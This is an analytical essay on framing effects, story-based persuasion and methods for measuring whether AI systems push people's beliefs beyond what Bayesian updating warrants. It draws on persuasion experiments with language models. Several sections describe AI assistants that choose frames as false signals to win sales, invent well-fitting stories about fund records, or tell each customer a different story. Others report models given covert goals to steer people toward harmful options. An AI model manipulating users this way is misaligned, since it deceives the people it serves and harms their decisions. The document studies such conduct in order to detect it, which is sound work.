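A speaker can change people's minds without adding a fact, an argument or a plea, by choosing how to word or explain what those people already know. Wording is harder for the Bayesian definition to judge than it looks, because speakers choose their words for reasons and a hearer can learn something from the choice. A perfect Bayesian may therefore react differently to two descriptions that mean the same thing, so a difference in how real people react isn't necessarily a departure from Bayesian updating.

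### The disease problem

In *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice*, Tversky and Kahneman (1981) asked students to imagine a disease that experts expected to kill 600 people, and to choose between two programmes against it. One group of 152 read that the first programme would save 200 people, while the second had a one-third chance of saving all 600 and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody; 72% chose the first programme. Another group of 155 read that 400 people would die under the first programme, while the second had a one-third chance that nobody would die and a two-thirds chance that all 600 would; only 22% chose the first programme.

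If 600 people are at risk, "200 will be saved" is true exactly when "400 will die" is true. Swapping one description for the other should therefore not change any probability, and someone who chooses by expected utility should pick the same programme either way. Yet a chatbot advising a health ministry could apparently reverse the ministry's decision by changing the description, without saying anything false or leaving out any fact.

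But the mistake may lie in how people value the outcomes rather than in the probabilities they assign. Tversky and Kahneman explain the reversal with prospect theory, according to which people judge outcomes as gains or losses from some reference point, and tend to avoid risks when choosing between gains and take them when choosing between losses. On this explanation, both groups believe the same things about the disease, so the excess shift is zero and the Bayesian definition doesn't cover the best-known framing effect. Holding the hearer's old preferences fixed, as a drafter might for emotional appeals, doesn't help much, because someone who has never thought about the disease may have no preference between the programmes until a description gives her one.

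A change of frame can also correct a mistake. Tversky and Kahneman gave 150 people two choices at once. The first was between a sure gain of $240 and a 25% chance of winning $1,000, and the second was between a sure loss of $750 and a 75% chance of losing $1,000. Of these people, 73% chose the sure gain and the risky loss. That pair amounts to a 25% chance of winning $240 and a 75% chance of losing $760. The opposite pair gives a 25% chance of winning $250 and a 75% chance of losing $750, which is better whatever happens. When another 86 people saw the pairs already added up, all of them chose the better one. An adviser that does this addition for a client reframes her choice but isn't manipulating her, because a counterpart that checks each step would accept the sum.

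### The choice of words as evidence

Sher and McKenzie (2006), in *Information Leakage from Logically Equivalent Frames*, argue that logical equivalence is the wrong test. They call two frames "information equivalent" only if a hearer can infer nothing relevant to her choice from the speaker's use of one rather than the other. In *Framing Effects and Rationality*, they explain that a hearer always learns a fact together with how a particular speaker worded it. If speakers prefer those words in some circumstances, the words are evidence of those circumstances.

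Whether a speaker calls a cup "half full" or "half empty" can be evidence of what it held before. In 2003, Craig McKenzie and Jonathan Nelson asked people to describe a four-ounce cup filled to the two-ounce line. According to a blog, Joyful Public Speaking's *Is the glass half full or half empty?* (2018), 88% called it half full if it had previously been empty, but only 31% did if it had previously been full. "Half full" therefore has a likelihood ratio of 0.88/0.31, or about 2.8, in favour of a cup that started empty. A hearer who thought the two histories equally likely should raise the probability that the cup started empty from 0.5 to 0.74. "Half empty" is stronger evidence that the cup started full, with a likelihood ratio of 0.69/0.12, or 5.75, so the same hearer should lower that probability from 0.5 to 0.15.

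These ratios vary between populations. Honda, Shirasuna and colleagues (2018) put nearly the same question to 200 people in Japan and found a much smaller difference (*Do People Explicitly Make a Frame Choice Based on the Reference Point?*).

| | Say "half full" if it was empty | Say "half full" if it was full | Probability it was empty, after "half full" | After "half empty" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
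| McKenzie and Nelson | 88% | 31% | 0.74 | 0.15 |
| Honda and colleagues | 40% | 21% | 0.66 | 0.43 |

Speakers may not know that they are conveying this information. In a second experiment, Honda and colleagues showed people a picture of a nearly empty or nearly full glass before asking them to describe a half-filled one. The first picture affected their choice of words, but nobody whose choice followed the pattern mentioned it as a reason. Listeners pick up the information too. Sher and McKenzie gave people one full glass and one empty one, and asked them to pour water from one to the other and then put either "a half-empty cup" or "a half-full cup" on the table. People asked for "a half-empty cup" chose the glass that had started full more often than those asked for "a half-full cup".

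The same inference could explain why patients prefer an operation with a 90% survival rate to one with a 10% fatality rate. If surgeons tend to mention survival when it is unusually high, a patient who hears about survival has some reason to think the operation compares well with others. *The Role of Inference in Attribute Framing Effects* (Leong, McKenzie and colleagues, 2017) tested whether inferences like this can produce a framing effect by themselves. Some students were told that a basketball player made 40% of his shots, and others that he missed 60%. On a ten-point scale of his value to a team, the first group rated him 4.93 on average and the second 3.42. Other students read one of the two wordings and guessed what percentage of shots a typical player makes. Those who read "made" guessed 42%, and those who read "missed" guessed 49%.

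The researchers then passed each guess to a new student, who read about the player in both wordings at once. Students who received a guess from someone in the "made" group rated the player 5.50, and the others rated him 4.46. The guesses alone produced a difference of about one point, compared with one and a half points for the frames themselves. Inference can therefore produce much of the effect, but this result doesn't show that it did so in the students who saw only one frame.

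An inference can be reasonable and still have little bearing on the decision. A patient who is choosing between hospitals should care whether 90% is better than usual. If she is choosing between this operation and no treatment, and already knows her chances with each, she learns almost nothing from the usual rate. The surgeon's wording might still suggest a recommendation, which would matter if the surgeon knew something about her case that the figures don't reflect.

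People can also infer too much about the world from what they have learned about a speaker. Holmes, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *How syntax promotes stereotypes*, showed 597 Americans a report that girls and boys do equally well at maths. Half read that girls do as well as boys, which makes boys the standard of comparison, and half read that boys do as well as girls. Among the 29% who did not name these sentences as having influenced them, 77% said boys were naturally better when boys were the standard, compared with 35% when girls were. People who were good at working out implied meanings were more likely to follow the frame, so poor reading doesn't explain the effect. But the wording is at most evidence of what the journalist assumes about boys, and a Bayesian would give far more weight to the equal test scores.

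### Does this explain the disease problem?

Sher and McKenzie are much less sure that information leakage explains choices between risky options, and they call their results preliminary. In one experiment, they described the two disease programmes in full, asked people which they preferred, and then had them complete a description for a committee. Of those who preferred the certain programme, 81% described it in terms of lives saved, compared with 48% of those who preferred the gamble. A hearer who starts with a probability of 0.5 that the speaker favours the certain programme should therefore raise it to 0.63 on hearing "saved" and lower it to 0.27 on hearing "die". This is a noticeable hint about the speaker's preference, but a hearer who already has "the exact scientific estimate" of the consequences has little reason to follow a stranger's preference.

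The descriptions may also differ more simply, in what they leave out. *A systematic review of risky-choice framing effects* points out that the usual wording gives only half the result of the certain programme, and that adding the other half radically changes the framing effect. "200 people will be saved" leaves open what happens to the other 400. If a hearer guesses that a tenth of them will survive anyway, she expects 240 survivors. "400 people will die" leaves open what happens to the other 200, and if she guesses that a tenth of them will die too, she expects 180. The gamble saves 200 on average in both versions, so she can choose the certain programme in the first version and the gamble in the second without contradicting herself.

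Some of Tversky and Kahneman's other results are harder to explain as inference. They offered people a game with a 25% chance of reaching a second stage, where players could have either a sure $30 or an 80% chance of $45. Players had to choose before the game began, and 74% chose the $30. Another group chose between a 25% chance of $30 and a 20% chance of $45. This is the same choice described in one step, but only 42% chose the $30. One participant in ten played for real money, by drawing a ball from a bag whose contents everyone knew. Participants could hardly have learned anything more about their chances from the wording, so a departure from rational choice is the likelier explanation. But the departure may be in how people weigh probabilities when choosing, which Bayes' rule doesn't govern.

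### Frames that carry no information

An AI system can use a frame as a false signal. Language models learn from human writing, so at first they probably choose between "half full" and "half empty" much as people do. Training them to make sales could lead them to choose a frame even when what it usually signals is false.

Suppose a patient thinks a clinic has a 0.5 probability of having better results than average. A booking assistant tells her that 80% of its patients recover. For simplicity, assume that the people she usually hears from mention recoveries when describing 88% of above-average clinics and 31% of the rest, as in the experiment with the cup. She correctly raises her probability to 0.74. But the assistant has learned that mentioning recoveries brings in bookings, and it would describe any clinic that way, so its wording has a likelihood ratio of 1. A patient who knew this would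 have stayed at 0.5.

The patient's Bayesian counterpart doesn't know this either, because it has only her information about the assistant, so it also moves to 0.74. Her excess shift is zero because she has updated correctly on a signal that the assistant faked. The Bayesian definition misses this case, as it misses successful lies, so the separate rule on deception has to cover it, even though the 80% figure is true.

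An evaluator can test the assistant without involving patients by asking it to describe several clinics with an 80% recovery rate, some in fields where 70% is normal and others where 90% is. If it always mentions the 80% who recover rather than the 20% who don't, its choice of frame carries no information about how a clinic compares with others in its field. The developer could then have it state both figures and the usual rate, so that patients wouldn't have to infer the comparison from the frame.

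People seem able to ignore frames when they know the speaker is against them. Leong and McKenzie (2018), in *Friend or Foe?*, had 73 pairs of students play a game in which one player chose a frame and the other guessed the reference point behind it. For the first sixteen rounds, both players scored when the guess was right. For the next sixteen, the first player scored only when the guess was wrong. The first players' choice of frame then no longer depended on the reference point, and the guessers stopped drawing different conclusions from different frames. But these students knew the scoring and received feedback. Someone booking a clinic may not know what the assistant earns from her, and she probably won't find out whether her inference was right.

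### Telling hearers that the frame is random

A frame can change someone's mind through reasonable inference or through a departure from Bayesian updating. An evaluator can separate the two by telling some hearers that a coin toss decided the wording. The result of a coin toss doesn't depend on the clinic or the usual recovery rate, so the likelihood ratio of the frame becomes 1. A Bayesian would then treat the two frames alike, and any difference that remains between real hearers is a departure.

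The experiment needs four groups, one for each combination of frame and explanation. Suppose when people think an adviser chose the words, 70% book after hearing that 80% of patients recover, and 50% book after hearing that 20% do not. Among people who know a coin flip chose the words, the figures are 62% and 54%. The difference falls from 20 points to 8, so about 12 points of the original effect came from inferences about the adviser and 8 from departures from Bayesian updating.

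Hearers have to believe that a coin toss chose the frame, and remember it, so it is better to toss the coin in front of them and ask them about it afterwards. The evaluator should also ask what they think the usual recovery rate is. If the frame still affects their answers, they are drawing an inference they know to be baseless, and their beliefs depart from Bayesian updating. If the frame changes their bookings but not their answers, it is probably affecting how they feel about the same facts, and the Bayesian definition doesn't apply.

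The test shows how people respond to frames, not whether a particular system's frames are honest. A system could fake every frame and still lead people only to reasonable inferences, as the booking assistant did. Evaluators therefore need both the test with several clinics and the one with the coin.

The outcome version, which compares a message's effect with that of silence, also has trouble with frames. An assistant that reports a recovery rate has to choose some wording, and Flusberg, Holmes and colleagues (2024) call framing an unavoidable feature of human communication. Silence would also deprive the patient of the figure, so it is a poor baseline for judging the wording. A description that gives both figures is a better baseline, but it isn't quite neutral, because Leong and colleagues note that such descriptions tend to produce fairly favourable ratings.

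### Stories about a known record

Speakers can also suggest what known facts mean. For example, a buyer may already know that prices in an area are high, and an estate agent says the schools are the reason. Schwartzstein and Sunderam (2019) study this kind of influence in *Using Models to Persuade*. They call an interpretation a "model", meaning a rule that specifies how probable the known facts would have been in each possible state of the world. Calling it a "story" avoids confusion with AI models.

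In their theory, the hearer adopts whichever story makes the known facts most probable. She ignores how plausible the story was to begin with, what the speaker stands to gain, and the fact that the speaker made up the story after seeing the data.

Suppose an investor considers a fund that lost money for three years and then made money for two. She thinks the results are luck, with an even chance of making or losing money each year. Any particular five-year record then has a probability of 0.5⁵, or about 0.03. A chatbot that sells the fund suggests that the fund's strategy changed in year four. On this story, the fund had a 0.75 probability of losing money each year before the change, and has had a 0.75 probability of making money each year since. The record then has a probability of 0.75⁵, or about 0.24. The investor adopts the story because it fits the record better, and now expects the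 fund to make money next year with probability 0.75.

A Bayesian would also consider how common such changes are. Suppose she gives the story a prior of 0.05, so that its odds are 1 to 19. The likelihood ratio is 0.75⁵/0.5⁵, or about 7.6:

1/19 × 7.6 = 0.4

This is a probability of 0.29 that the strategy changed. She would expect an up year with probability

0.29 × 0.75 + 0.71 × 0.5 = 0.57

The investor's excess shift is therefore 0.18, out of a total shift of 0.25. Most of the excess comes from ignoring how rare such changes are. If she had treated the two stories as equally likely beforehand and then updated correctly, she would have reached 0.72. She adds the last 0.03 by treating the better story as certain.

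In an example from Schwartzstein and Sunderam, an entrepreneur's first two companies failed and the next three succeeded. An investor who thinks one success rate applies to all five expects the next company to succeed with probability 57%. If a speaker persuades the investor that only the last three matter, the estimate rises to 80%. The speaker's story fits the record five times as well as the investor's original one, even though the original is true in the example. False stories do especially well when the facts are mostly random, because a true story that attributes them to chance makes any particular pattern look improbable.

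Chance also produces many patterns that seem to need explaining. Of the 32 possible sequences of up and down years in a five-year record, four are a run of down years followed by a run of up years. One in eight funds run by coin toss would therefore have a record that perfectly fits a story about a change for the better. More data does not necessarily protect the investor, since a longer record gives the speaker more years in which to say the change happened.

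A story can persuade only so much, because the better it fits the facts, the less surprising it makes them, and unsurprising facts should not change anyone's mind much. Schwartzstein and Sunderam point out that nobody could use one successful free throw to present a basketball player as the next LeBron James. That would take a story in which only players of that quality can make free throws, and such players are so extremely rare that, if the story were true, seeing a successful free throw would have been almost impossible.

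### Explanation or manipulation

The investor had never considered a change of strategy, so it is unclear what prior her Bayesian counterpart should give it. With a prior of zero, the counterpart could never accept a new explanation, and the definition would count a doctor as manipulative for suggesting a disease the patient had never heard of. The evaluator has to supply a reasonable prior, and the result depends heavily on it.

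| Prior for "the strategy changed in year four" | Counterpart's probability of an up year | Investor's excess shift |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.52 | 0.23 |
| 0.05 | 0.57 | 0.18 |
| 0.20 | 0.66 | 0.09 |
| 0.50 | 0.72 | 0.03 |

With a prior of 0.05, the chatbot manipulates the investor under the process version, since the story would not have moved her counterpart close to 0.75. It also meets the exploitation clause if training taught it to tell such stories because people adopt whatever fits best. With a prior of 0.50, the excess is small enough to ignore. An evaluator could estimate the prior for funds by counting how many have changed their strategy in a given year, but may have nothing to count when the chatbot explains why a marriage failed or a war began.

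The outcome version gives similar results here. Silence would have left the investor at 0.5. If the Bayesian posterior is 0.57, the story leaves her further from it than silence would, so the chatbot manipulates her. If the prior is above about 0.12, the story brings her closer to the posterior, and the outcome version permits telling it even though she still believes the story too strongly.

Under the bypassing account, the story isn't manipulation on any of these priors, because the investor compares two explanations, checks each against the record and chooses the one that fits better. Of the two accounts, only the Bayesian definition can identify the mistake in her reasoning, as with the car buyer who deliberates over the coolant figures.

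The same story can be a good explanation if the speaker has a reason for it beyond its fit with the figures. Suppose the chatbot knows that the fund replaced its manager at the start of year four. Telling the investor this gives both her and her counterpart evidence that makes a change of strategy much more likely. If the chatbot knows that nothing changed, it deceives her by telling the story. The hardest case is a chatbot that doesn't know whether anything changed and offers the story only because it fits the figures. It should call the story a guess, mention luck as the alternative, and say how often funds change strategy.

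Whether the story benefits the investor is a separate question. Suppose the fund earns her $200 in an up year and loses her $300 in a down year, so investing is worthwhile only if the probability of an up year is above 0.6. On average, she gains $75 from the story if the strategy really changed and loses $50 if the record was luck. In their *Online Appendix*, Schwartzstein and Sunderam similarly divide the effect of persuasion into what the hearer gains by replacing her own story with the true one and what she gains or loses because the speaker's story differs from the true one. A hearer who adopts the best-fitting story can lose on average, even if she had the right story to begin with, unlike the judge who faced the prosecutor's selected evidence, who could not expect to lose by listening.

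An evaluator could test a chatbot's explanations by giving it fund records generated by coin tosses. A careful system would usually attribute these to luck, while one that had learned to sell would keep attributing them to changes of strategy. The evaluator could also show the chatbot the same record twice, once while it is selling the fund and once while it is selling a rival. If it credits a change of strategy in the first conversation and luck in the second, it is choosing its explanation to suit the sale.

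Honest speakers can also be tempted to mislead. Suppose the chatbot has already convinced the investor, and her own adviser wants to correct her. "It was just luck" is true but fits the record badly, so she rejects it. The adviser could instead say that the fund follows interest rates, which happened to hurt it for three years and help it for two, and that nobody knows what they will do next. The record would be certain if this story were true, so she accepts it and returns to 0.5, which is much closer to the Bayesian posterior of 0.57 than the 0.75 she had reached. Schwartzstein and Sunderam find that a speaker who wants people to have correct beliefs is often better off telling an untrue story of this kind when others are competing to persuade them. The outcome version would permit the adviser's story, and only the rule on deception would stop the adviser from inventing the link to interest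 rates.

Schwartzstein and Sunderam also show that a speaker can persuade more people by privately telling each one a different story. A television advertiser needs one story that suits everybody, but a chatbot can tell one customer that the strategy changed and another that the market changed. Neither customer would notice the conflict, so the developer would have to look for it by comparing what the chatbot tells different people about the same record.

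## Testing the definition on measured human responses to AI

To test whether a chatbot manipulates real people, an evaluator has to use what they report before and after talking to it to estimate their excess shift, which is how much further their beliefs moved than Bayesian updating warrants. People's priors, and the likelihoods they ought to use, are hard to observe. Most experiments on AI persuasion measure how far beliefs moved but not how far they should have moved, so they can show that a system is persuasive but rarely that it exploits departures from Bayesian updating.

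### Measuring an excess shift

Measurement is easiest when the evaluator controls the frequencies. Suppose 400 people each judge a simulated used car. They read that 30% of the cars have an engine fault, and that coolant entries appear in the records of 40% of faulty cars and 10% of sound ones. An AI assistant then tells each person that their car's record has such an entry. A perfect Bayesian would raise the odds of a fault from 3:7 to 12:7, a probability of 0.63. If people's average estimate is then 0.75, the average excess shift is 0.12.

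The evaluator asks for each person's prior before the conversation starts. Some people answer 50 when they mean that they have no idea, which produces a spike of answers at exactly 50. Answers also vary by chance each time a person is asked, so people chosen for their extreme first answers will tend to give more moderate ones later, whatever the assistant says. The evaluator can measure this drift with a control group that hears nothing relevant to the claim. *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing* (Moore, Goodman and colleagues, 2026) used such a group. Its members might rate the claim that social media are making people stupid, but talk to the model about whether dogs are better than cats.

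Next, the evaluator has to establish what the assistant conveyed to each participant, because in free conversation this varies and may differ from what the evaluator planned. In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) recorded beforehand which answer a model gave to each question. In 72 later conversations, participants reached the right answer although the model's recorded answer was wrong. In 20 of those, the model had given the right answer this time. The transcripts show this, but from the belief ratings alone these participants would appear to have resisted a wrong answer.

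Researchers measure the posterior after the conversation, when people may report what they think the researchers want to hear. Paying them for accuracy helps, and so does offering a bet, because a person who reports 0.9 but won't bet at those odds probably doesn't believe it. The result also depends on when researchers ask. Moore and colleagues asked for a rating after every message and found that the people whose ratings moved most moved early and then drifted part of the way back.

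The fourth step is to estimate the likelihood ratio that the message warranted. The evaluator chose this ratio in the car task, but elsewhere it has to be estimated from evidence such as the speaker's record. On questions with two possible answers, a source that is right 75% of the time warrants a ratio of 3. If the evaluator can defend only a range of ratios, they should calculate the Bayesian posterior across the whole range. With a prior of 0.3, ratios between 2 and 6 give posteriors from 0.46 to 0.72, so someone who reports 0.70 may have made no mistake.

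Finally, the evaluator subtracts the Bayesian posterior from the reported one separately for each person, because working from group averages gives the wrong answer. Suppose half the people start at 0.1 and half at 0.9, and all receive evidence with a likelihood ratio of 4. Bayes' rule takes them to 0.31 and 0.97, which average 0.64. Applying the rule to their average prior of 0.5 gives 0.80, and an evaluator who used that figure would overlook an average excess of up to 0.16. Errors can also cancel in a correctly calculated average, if half the group overreacts and half underreacts, so the evaluator should report the spread as well.

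An excess shift alone doesn't show that the assistant caused it. *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals* (Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler, 2021) found that people overreact to weak evidence and underreact to strong evidence, both in a controlled experiment and in betting and financial markets. Some excess is therefore likely whenever the evidence is weak, whoever presents it. To measure how much, a second group should read the same coolant entry on a plain card. If that group ends at 0.70, people's ordinary errors account for 0.07 of the excess and the assistant's wording accounts for the other 0.05.

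### A test that needs no likelihoods

*Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating* (Augenblick and Rabin, 2019) develops a test that uses only the beliefs people report. The test compares how much someone changes her mind with how much more certain she becomes. Movement is the sum of the squared changes in her probability, p. Uncertainty is p(1−p), which is highest at 0.5 and falls to zero at 0 and 1. For a Bayesian, expected movement equals the expected fall in uncertainty, whatever the evidence.

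The proof takes one line of algebra. If her probability is p now and q after the next piece of evidence, then

(q − p)² − [p(1 − p) − q(1 − q)] = (2p − 1)(p − q)

By the martingale property, a Bayesian expects q to average p, so the right-hand side averages zero.

On the test drive with the suspect gearbox, a Bayesian buyer goes from 0.2 to 0.43 if the car whines, which has probability 0.28, and to 0.11 if it doesn't. Her expected movement is

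0.28 × (0.43 − 0.2)² + 0.72 × (0.11 − 0.2)² = 0.020

Her uncertainty starts at 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.160 and averages 0.140 afterwards, so it also falls by 0.020. The table adds two buyers who follow Grether's rule, one who neglects base rates (α = 0.5) and one who underreacts to evidence (β = 0.5).

| Buyer | After a whine | After silence | Expected movement | Expected fall in uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
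| Bayesian | 0.43 | 0.11 | 0.020 | 0.020 |
| Neglects base rates | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.045 | −0.022 |
| Underreacts | 0.30 | 0.15 | 0.005 | 0.009 |

The buyer who neglects base rates changes her mind a lot and ends up less certain on average, while the buyer who underreacts gains more certainty than her small changes in belief justify. An evaluator could detect both errors without knowing how often worn gearboxes whine.

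The test can also flag a single long conversation. Augenblick and Rabin prove that a Bayesian who starts at 0.5 has at most a 5% chance of total movement above 2.69. A user who goes from 0.5 to 0.8 and then swings between 0.8 and 0.2 eight times exceeds that limit, even though no single swing is unusual.

But the test has limitations. The factor 2p − 1 is zero when p is 0.5, so the test can't detect mistakes in a step that starts at 0.5, and many persuasion experiments deliberately recruit undecided people. Careless answers also count as movement. If someone's belief stays at 0.2 but each of her reports is randomly 0.1 too high or too low, her expected movement between two reports is 0.02, as much as the Bayesian's over the whole test drive. The test also needs a lot of data. Augenblick and Rabin advise against using their main version on data with less than 3 units of total movement, and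 reaching 3 units would take about 150 Bayesian buyers.

People also often depart from Bayesian updating when no one is manipulating them. In a forecasting project where more than three thousand people predicted nearly 300 geopolitical events, Augenblick and Rabin found that beliefs moved 20% more than uncertainty fell. An evaluator would have to show that excess movement among people who talk to the chatbot is above a figure like this, not just above zero.

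### Shifts that the experimenter can predict

The test assumes that people's priors match the real chances, and most persuasion experiments break this assumption by design. Suppose a participant gives a claim a probability of 0.2 and thinks an assistant's verdicts have a likelihood ratio of 3. By her own probabilities, the assistant might call the claim true or false, and her expected posterior is 0.2. But the experimenter has told the assistant to call every claim true, and can predict that her probability will rise to 0.43.

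She updated correctly on what she knew, and the martingale property still holds under her own probabilities. But if everyone in the experiment updated as she did, the test would give a false positive, because each person's movement would be 0.052 while their uncertainty would have risen by 0.085.

Moore and colleagues' data would pose the same problem. They include the turn-by-turn ratings that the test needs, but the model always argued against the participant's starting view and so pushed ratings towards the middle of the scale, so even perfect Bayesians would have shown excess movement. To use the test properly, an evaluator could draw claims at random from a pool, tell people what share of the pool is true and how often the assistant is right, and then make the assistant right exactly that often.

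### Manipulative cues and hidden motives

Akbulut and colleagues at Google DeepMind divided participants into three groups. The first talked to Gemini 3 Pro, which had instructions to pursue a covert goal using manipulative cues, such as appeals to fear or guilt. The second talked to the same model, which again had a covert goal but was told not to deceive and had no instruction to manipulate. The third read information cards that also favoured one side. In the policy experiments, 30.3% of the model's replies to the first group contained a manipulative cue, compared with 8.8% of its replies to the second. Both groups that talked to the model changed their opinions more than the group that read the cards, but the researchers found no significant difference between those two groups. Opinions tended to change less in conversations that included appeals to fear or guilt.

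These results suggest that the cues contributed little to the persuasion, but they can't show whether people updated correctly. The cards and the conversations contained different information, and nobody estimated how much either should have changed people's beliefs. The main measures also discard the size of each change, which an evaluator would need. Someone who went from 49 to 51 on the 100-point scale counted as having changed sides, while someone who went from 10 to 45 did not. The finance experiments measured "belief" by how people divided $1,000 between two funds, which depends on their appetite for risk as well as on the probabilities they assign. A fourth group that read the model's factual claims as a plain list would have helped, because its members would have had the same evidence without the conversation.

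In *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025) gave 233 people hypothetical decisions about money or emotional problems, each with one good option and three harmful ones. Participants rated the options, discussed them with an AI agent and rated them again. A neutral agent tried to help. A manipulative agent secretly aimed to promote a harmful option, and a third agent had the same kind of aim plus a set of established psychological tactics.

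| Agent | Shifted towards a harmful option, financial | Shifted towards a harmful option, emotional |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 35.8% | 12.8% |
| Manipulative | 62.3% | 42.3% |
| Manipulative, with tactics | 59.6% | 41.5% |

The harm is clear, but a trusting Bayesian might have behaved the same way. Suppose a participant gives her favourite option a 0.4 probability of being the best and each of the other three 0.2. She thinks the agent names the best option 80% of the time and otherwise picks one of the rest at random. If it recommends an option other than her favourite, her probability for that option should rise from 0.2 to 0.75, and she should switch.

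The hidden aim was enough on its own and the tactics added nothing, which fits this explanation. The feedback fits too, since more than three quarters of the people who talked to either manipulative agent called it helpful. The agents had misled people about whose interests they served, which falls under the rule on deception. The experiment suits Tarsney's definition much better, because the researchers knew which option a well-informed person would endorse.

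### Overseers who know that the model is sometimes wrong

Recchia and colleagues came closer to measuring an excess shift because they controlled how reliable the speaker was. In their first study, 192 people each answered four two-choice questions on contract law, evidence law, medicine and Lojban, an invented language. They then talked to an OpenAI model and answered again. Participants knew that the model was correct "most of the time, but not all of the time", and it was right on three of each person's four questions. Half also read the model's arguments for both answers before the conversation.

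People who had read both arguments moved towards the model's answer by 1.07 in log-odds, and the others moved by 1.60. A bare answer from a source that is right 75% of the time warrants a shift of ln 3, or 1.10. Someone starting from a probability of 0.50 should therefore reach 0.75. A shift of 1.07 would take her to 0.74, and a shift of 1.60 would take her to 0.83.

The study can't establish which group departed further from Bayes' rule. Measured against a figure of 75%, the first group updated correctly and the second overreacted by 0.08, but nobody had told participants that figure. A person who took "most of the time" to mean 83% would have been right to move by 1.60. Participants also had whole conversations to go on, not just answers. These evidently carried some information, since people moved by 1.51 when the model's recorded answer was right and by only 0.80 when it was wrong. The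 smaller shift also didn't make people better judges overall. Those who had read both arguments were more accurate when the model was wrong, but their final probabilities were worse calibrated across all the questions.

In the second study, Recchia and colleagues showed 106 freelancers GPT-4's answers to 48 questions each and asked them to spend about 20 minutes researching each one online. The answers were again right 75% of the time. After the research, the freelancers were more confident in the model's answers, even the wrong ones. This also happened among those who earned $15 for each correct answer.

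Good evidence should do the opposite on average. Suppose a search finds support for 80% of right answers and 40% of wrong ones. Finding support then has a likelihood ratio of 2, and finding none has a ratio of 1/3. When the answer is wrong, a Bayesian's log-odds change on average by

0.4 × ln 2 + 0.6 × ln(1/3) = −0.38

Someone who counts the support she finds but ignores searches that find none would instead gain 0.28 on average. The researchers suspect that people made this kind of mistake, growing more confident whenever they confirmed any of the model's claims.

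This is the best evidence of a departure from Bayesian updating in any of these experiments, though it isn't conclusive. The web may be misleading on exactly the questions GPT-4 gets wrong, in which case people misjudged their sources. The result isn't evidence of manipulation, because GPT-4 wasn't instructed to exploit anyone's bias. An AI system that learned to fill its wrong answers with easily confirmed details would be exploiting this bias.

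### Assistants that are always wrong

Jones and colleagues also varied the speaker's track record. In their first experiment, 123 students discussed five questions with a model and learned the right answer after each conversation. For some students, the model argued for the wrong answer on all of the first four questions. On the fifth, the model always disagreed with the student, and it still persuaded 61% of this group, although the researchers expected only about 40% to switch by chance.

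A student who started out treating every accuracy rate from 0 to 100% as equally likely should expect the model to be right one time in six after four failures. Its advice would then count as evidence against the answer it recommended. But students had probably used chatbots before. If that experience counted as much as eight right answers and two wrong ones, a student should expect the model to be right eight times in fourteen, or 57%, after the four failures, and if she had no view of her own, she should still lean towards its answer. Nobody asked the students beforehand how much they trusted the model, so the evaluator can't choose between these two calculations.

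The third experiment had 420 participants and a better comparison. On the last question, the adviser always argued against a correct answer that the participant had given with great confidence. Some participants had a conversation with the adviser, while others saw only a one-line statement of the answer it claimed was correct. The table shows how many adopted the wrong answer.

| Adviser's record on the first four questions | One-line statement | Conversation |
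|---|---|---|
| Always right, with feedback | 25% | 67% |
| Always wrong, with feedback | 6% | 21% |
| Always right, no feedback | 19% | 38% |
| Always wrong, no feedback | 16% | 48% |

The one-line statement measures how much people trusted the source alone. Any further effect of the conversation must have come from its content or manner, and since the answer was wrong, any argument for it had to contain a false premise or a bad step. The difference matters because a perfect reasoner can reject a bad step but may have no way to detect an invented fact. Across the four experiments, 94% of the conversations in which a model argued for a wrong answer included false statements. An evaluator could separate the two by having the model argue only from premises that participants can check, so that anyone it persuades has accepted a bad step.

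The study also shows that stated priors can be unreliable. In the second experiment, students answered only 49% of the two-choice questions correctly, no better than guessing, but reported an average confidence of 64 on a scale where the researchers treated 0 as a coin toss. A student who reports a confidence of 95 and then defers to the model may be correcting an inflated prior rather than overreacting to the model.

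### Simulated hearers

Human experiments are slow, so evaluators may prefer to test a system on simulated people. Moore and colleagues built a simulated hearer around a Bayesian network, a set of linked claims in which a change in the probability of one claim changes the probabilities of others. For example, the claim that social media are making people stupid might be linked to the claim that short videos reduce attention spans. A language model splits each message into separate arguments and estimates which claims each one supports and how strongly. The network then updates, and the language model writes a reply that fits the hearer's new beliefs.

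Another language model scored how human the conversations and belief changes looked. It gave the network's hearer 81 out of 100, real people 80, and language models that were only told to play a hearer about 64. The choice of simulator also changed which AI persuaders ranked best, so a system could look safer or more dangerous depending on the simulator.

This hearer gives extra weight to logical, emotional or authoritative language, depending on the personality the researchers assign to it, so it isn't a Bayesian counterpart despite its name. An evaluator could run the network with and without the personality and treat the difference as an estimate of the excess shift. In both runs, though, the likelihood ratios would be only a language model's estimates of how strongly each argument supports a claim.

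In *Using Cognitive Models to Improve Language Model Simulation of Human Persuasion Games*, Cheng, Shen and colleagues (2026) gave language models explicit rules for updating beliefs. The models played a court hearing evidence from historical trials at the Old Bailey in London. They were told to update by Bayes' rule, by Grether's rule, by moving only part of the way to the Bayesian posterior, or by favouring a belief they already held. Large models could roughly follow these rules from a prompt, but small ones needed training. Without these instructions, large models behaved much like Bayesians, so an evaluator who uses such a model to stand in for a typical user will tend to miss manipulation that would work on people.

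No single updating rule provides the hardest test. As Cheng and colleagues report, de Clippel and Zhang showed that, for any two rules in a broad class, a hearer who follows one is easier to persuade in some problems and harder in others than a hearer who follows the other. In the prosecutor's original case, where the prior probability of guilt was 0.3 and the judge convicted at 0.5, the judge's neglect of base rates raised the prosecutor's best conviction rate from 60% to 76%. If the prior is 0.6 and the judge convicts only at 0.7, the same bias lowers it from 86% to 81%. A strategy that works best on one hearer may also fail on another, so an evaluator needs many kinds of simulated hearers and problems.

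Training on simulated hearers can also make systems more manipulative. Cheng and colleagues trained small models to persuade, and those that practised on hearers with varied biases changed beliefs by 2.5% to 12% more than those that practised only on Bayesian ones. A developer who uses biased hearers to test a system should therefore keep them out of its training, unless the training penalises excess shift.

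### What a certificate could say

These methods can't certify that a system is non-manipulative in general. They could support a narrower claim, for example that in certain tasks and with certain groups of people, the system added at most 0.05 to the excess shift that the same evidence produced on a plain card. To establish this, the whole margin of error has to lie below that limit, so a result that is merely "not significant" isn't enough.

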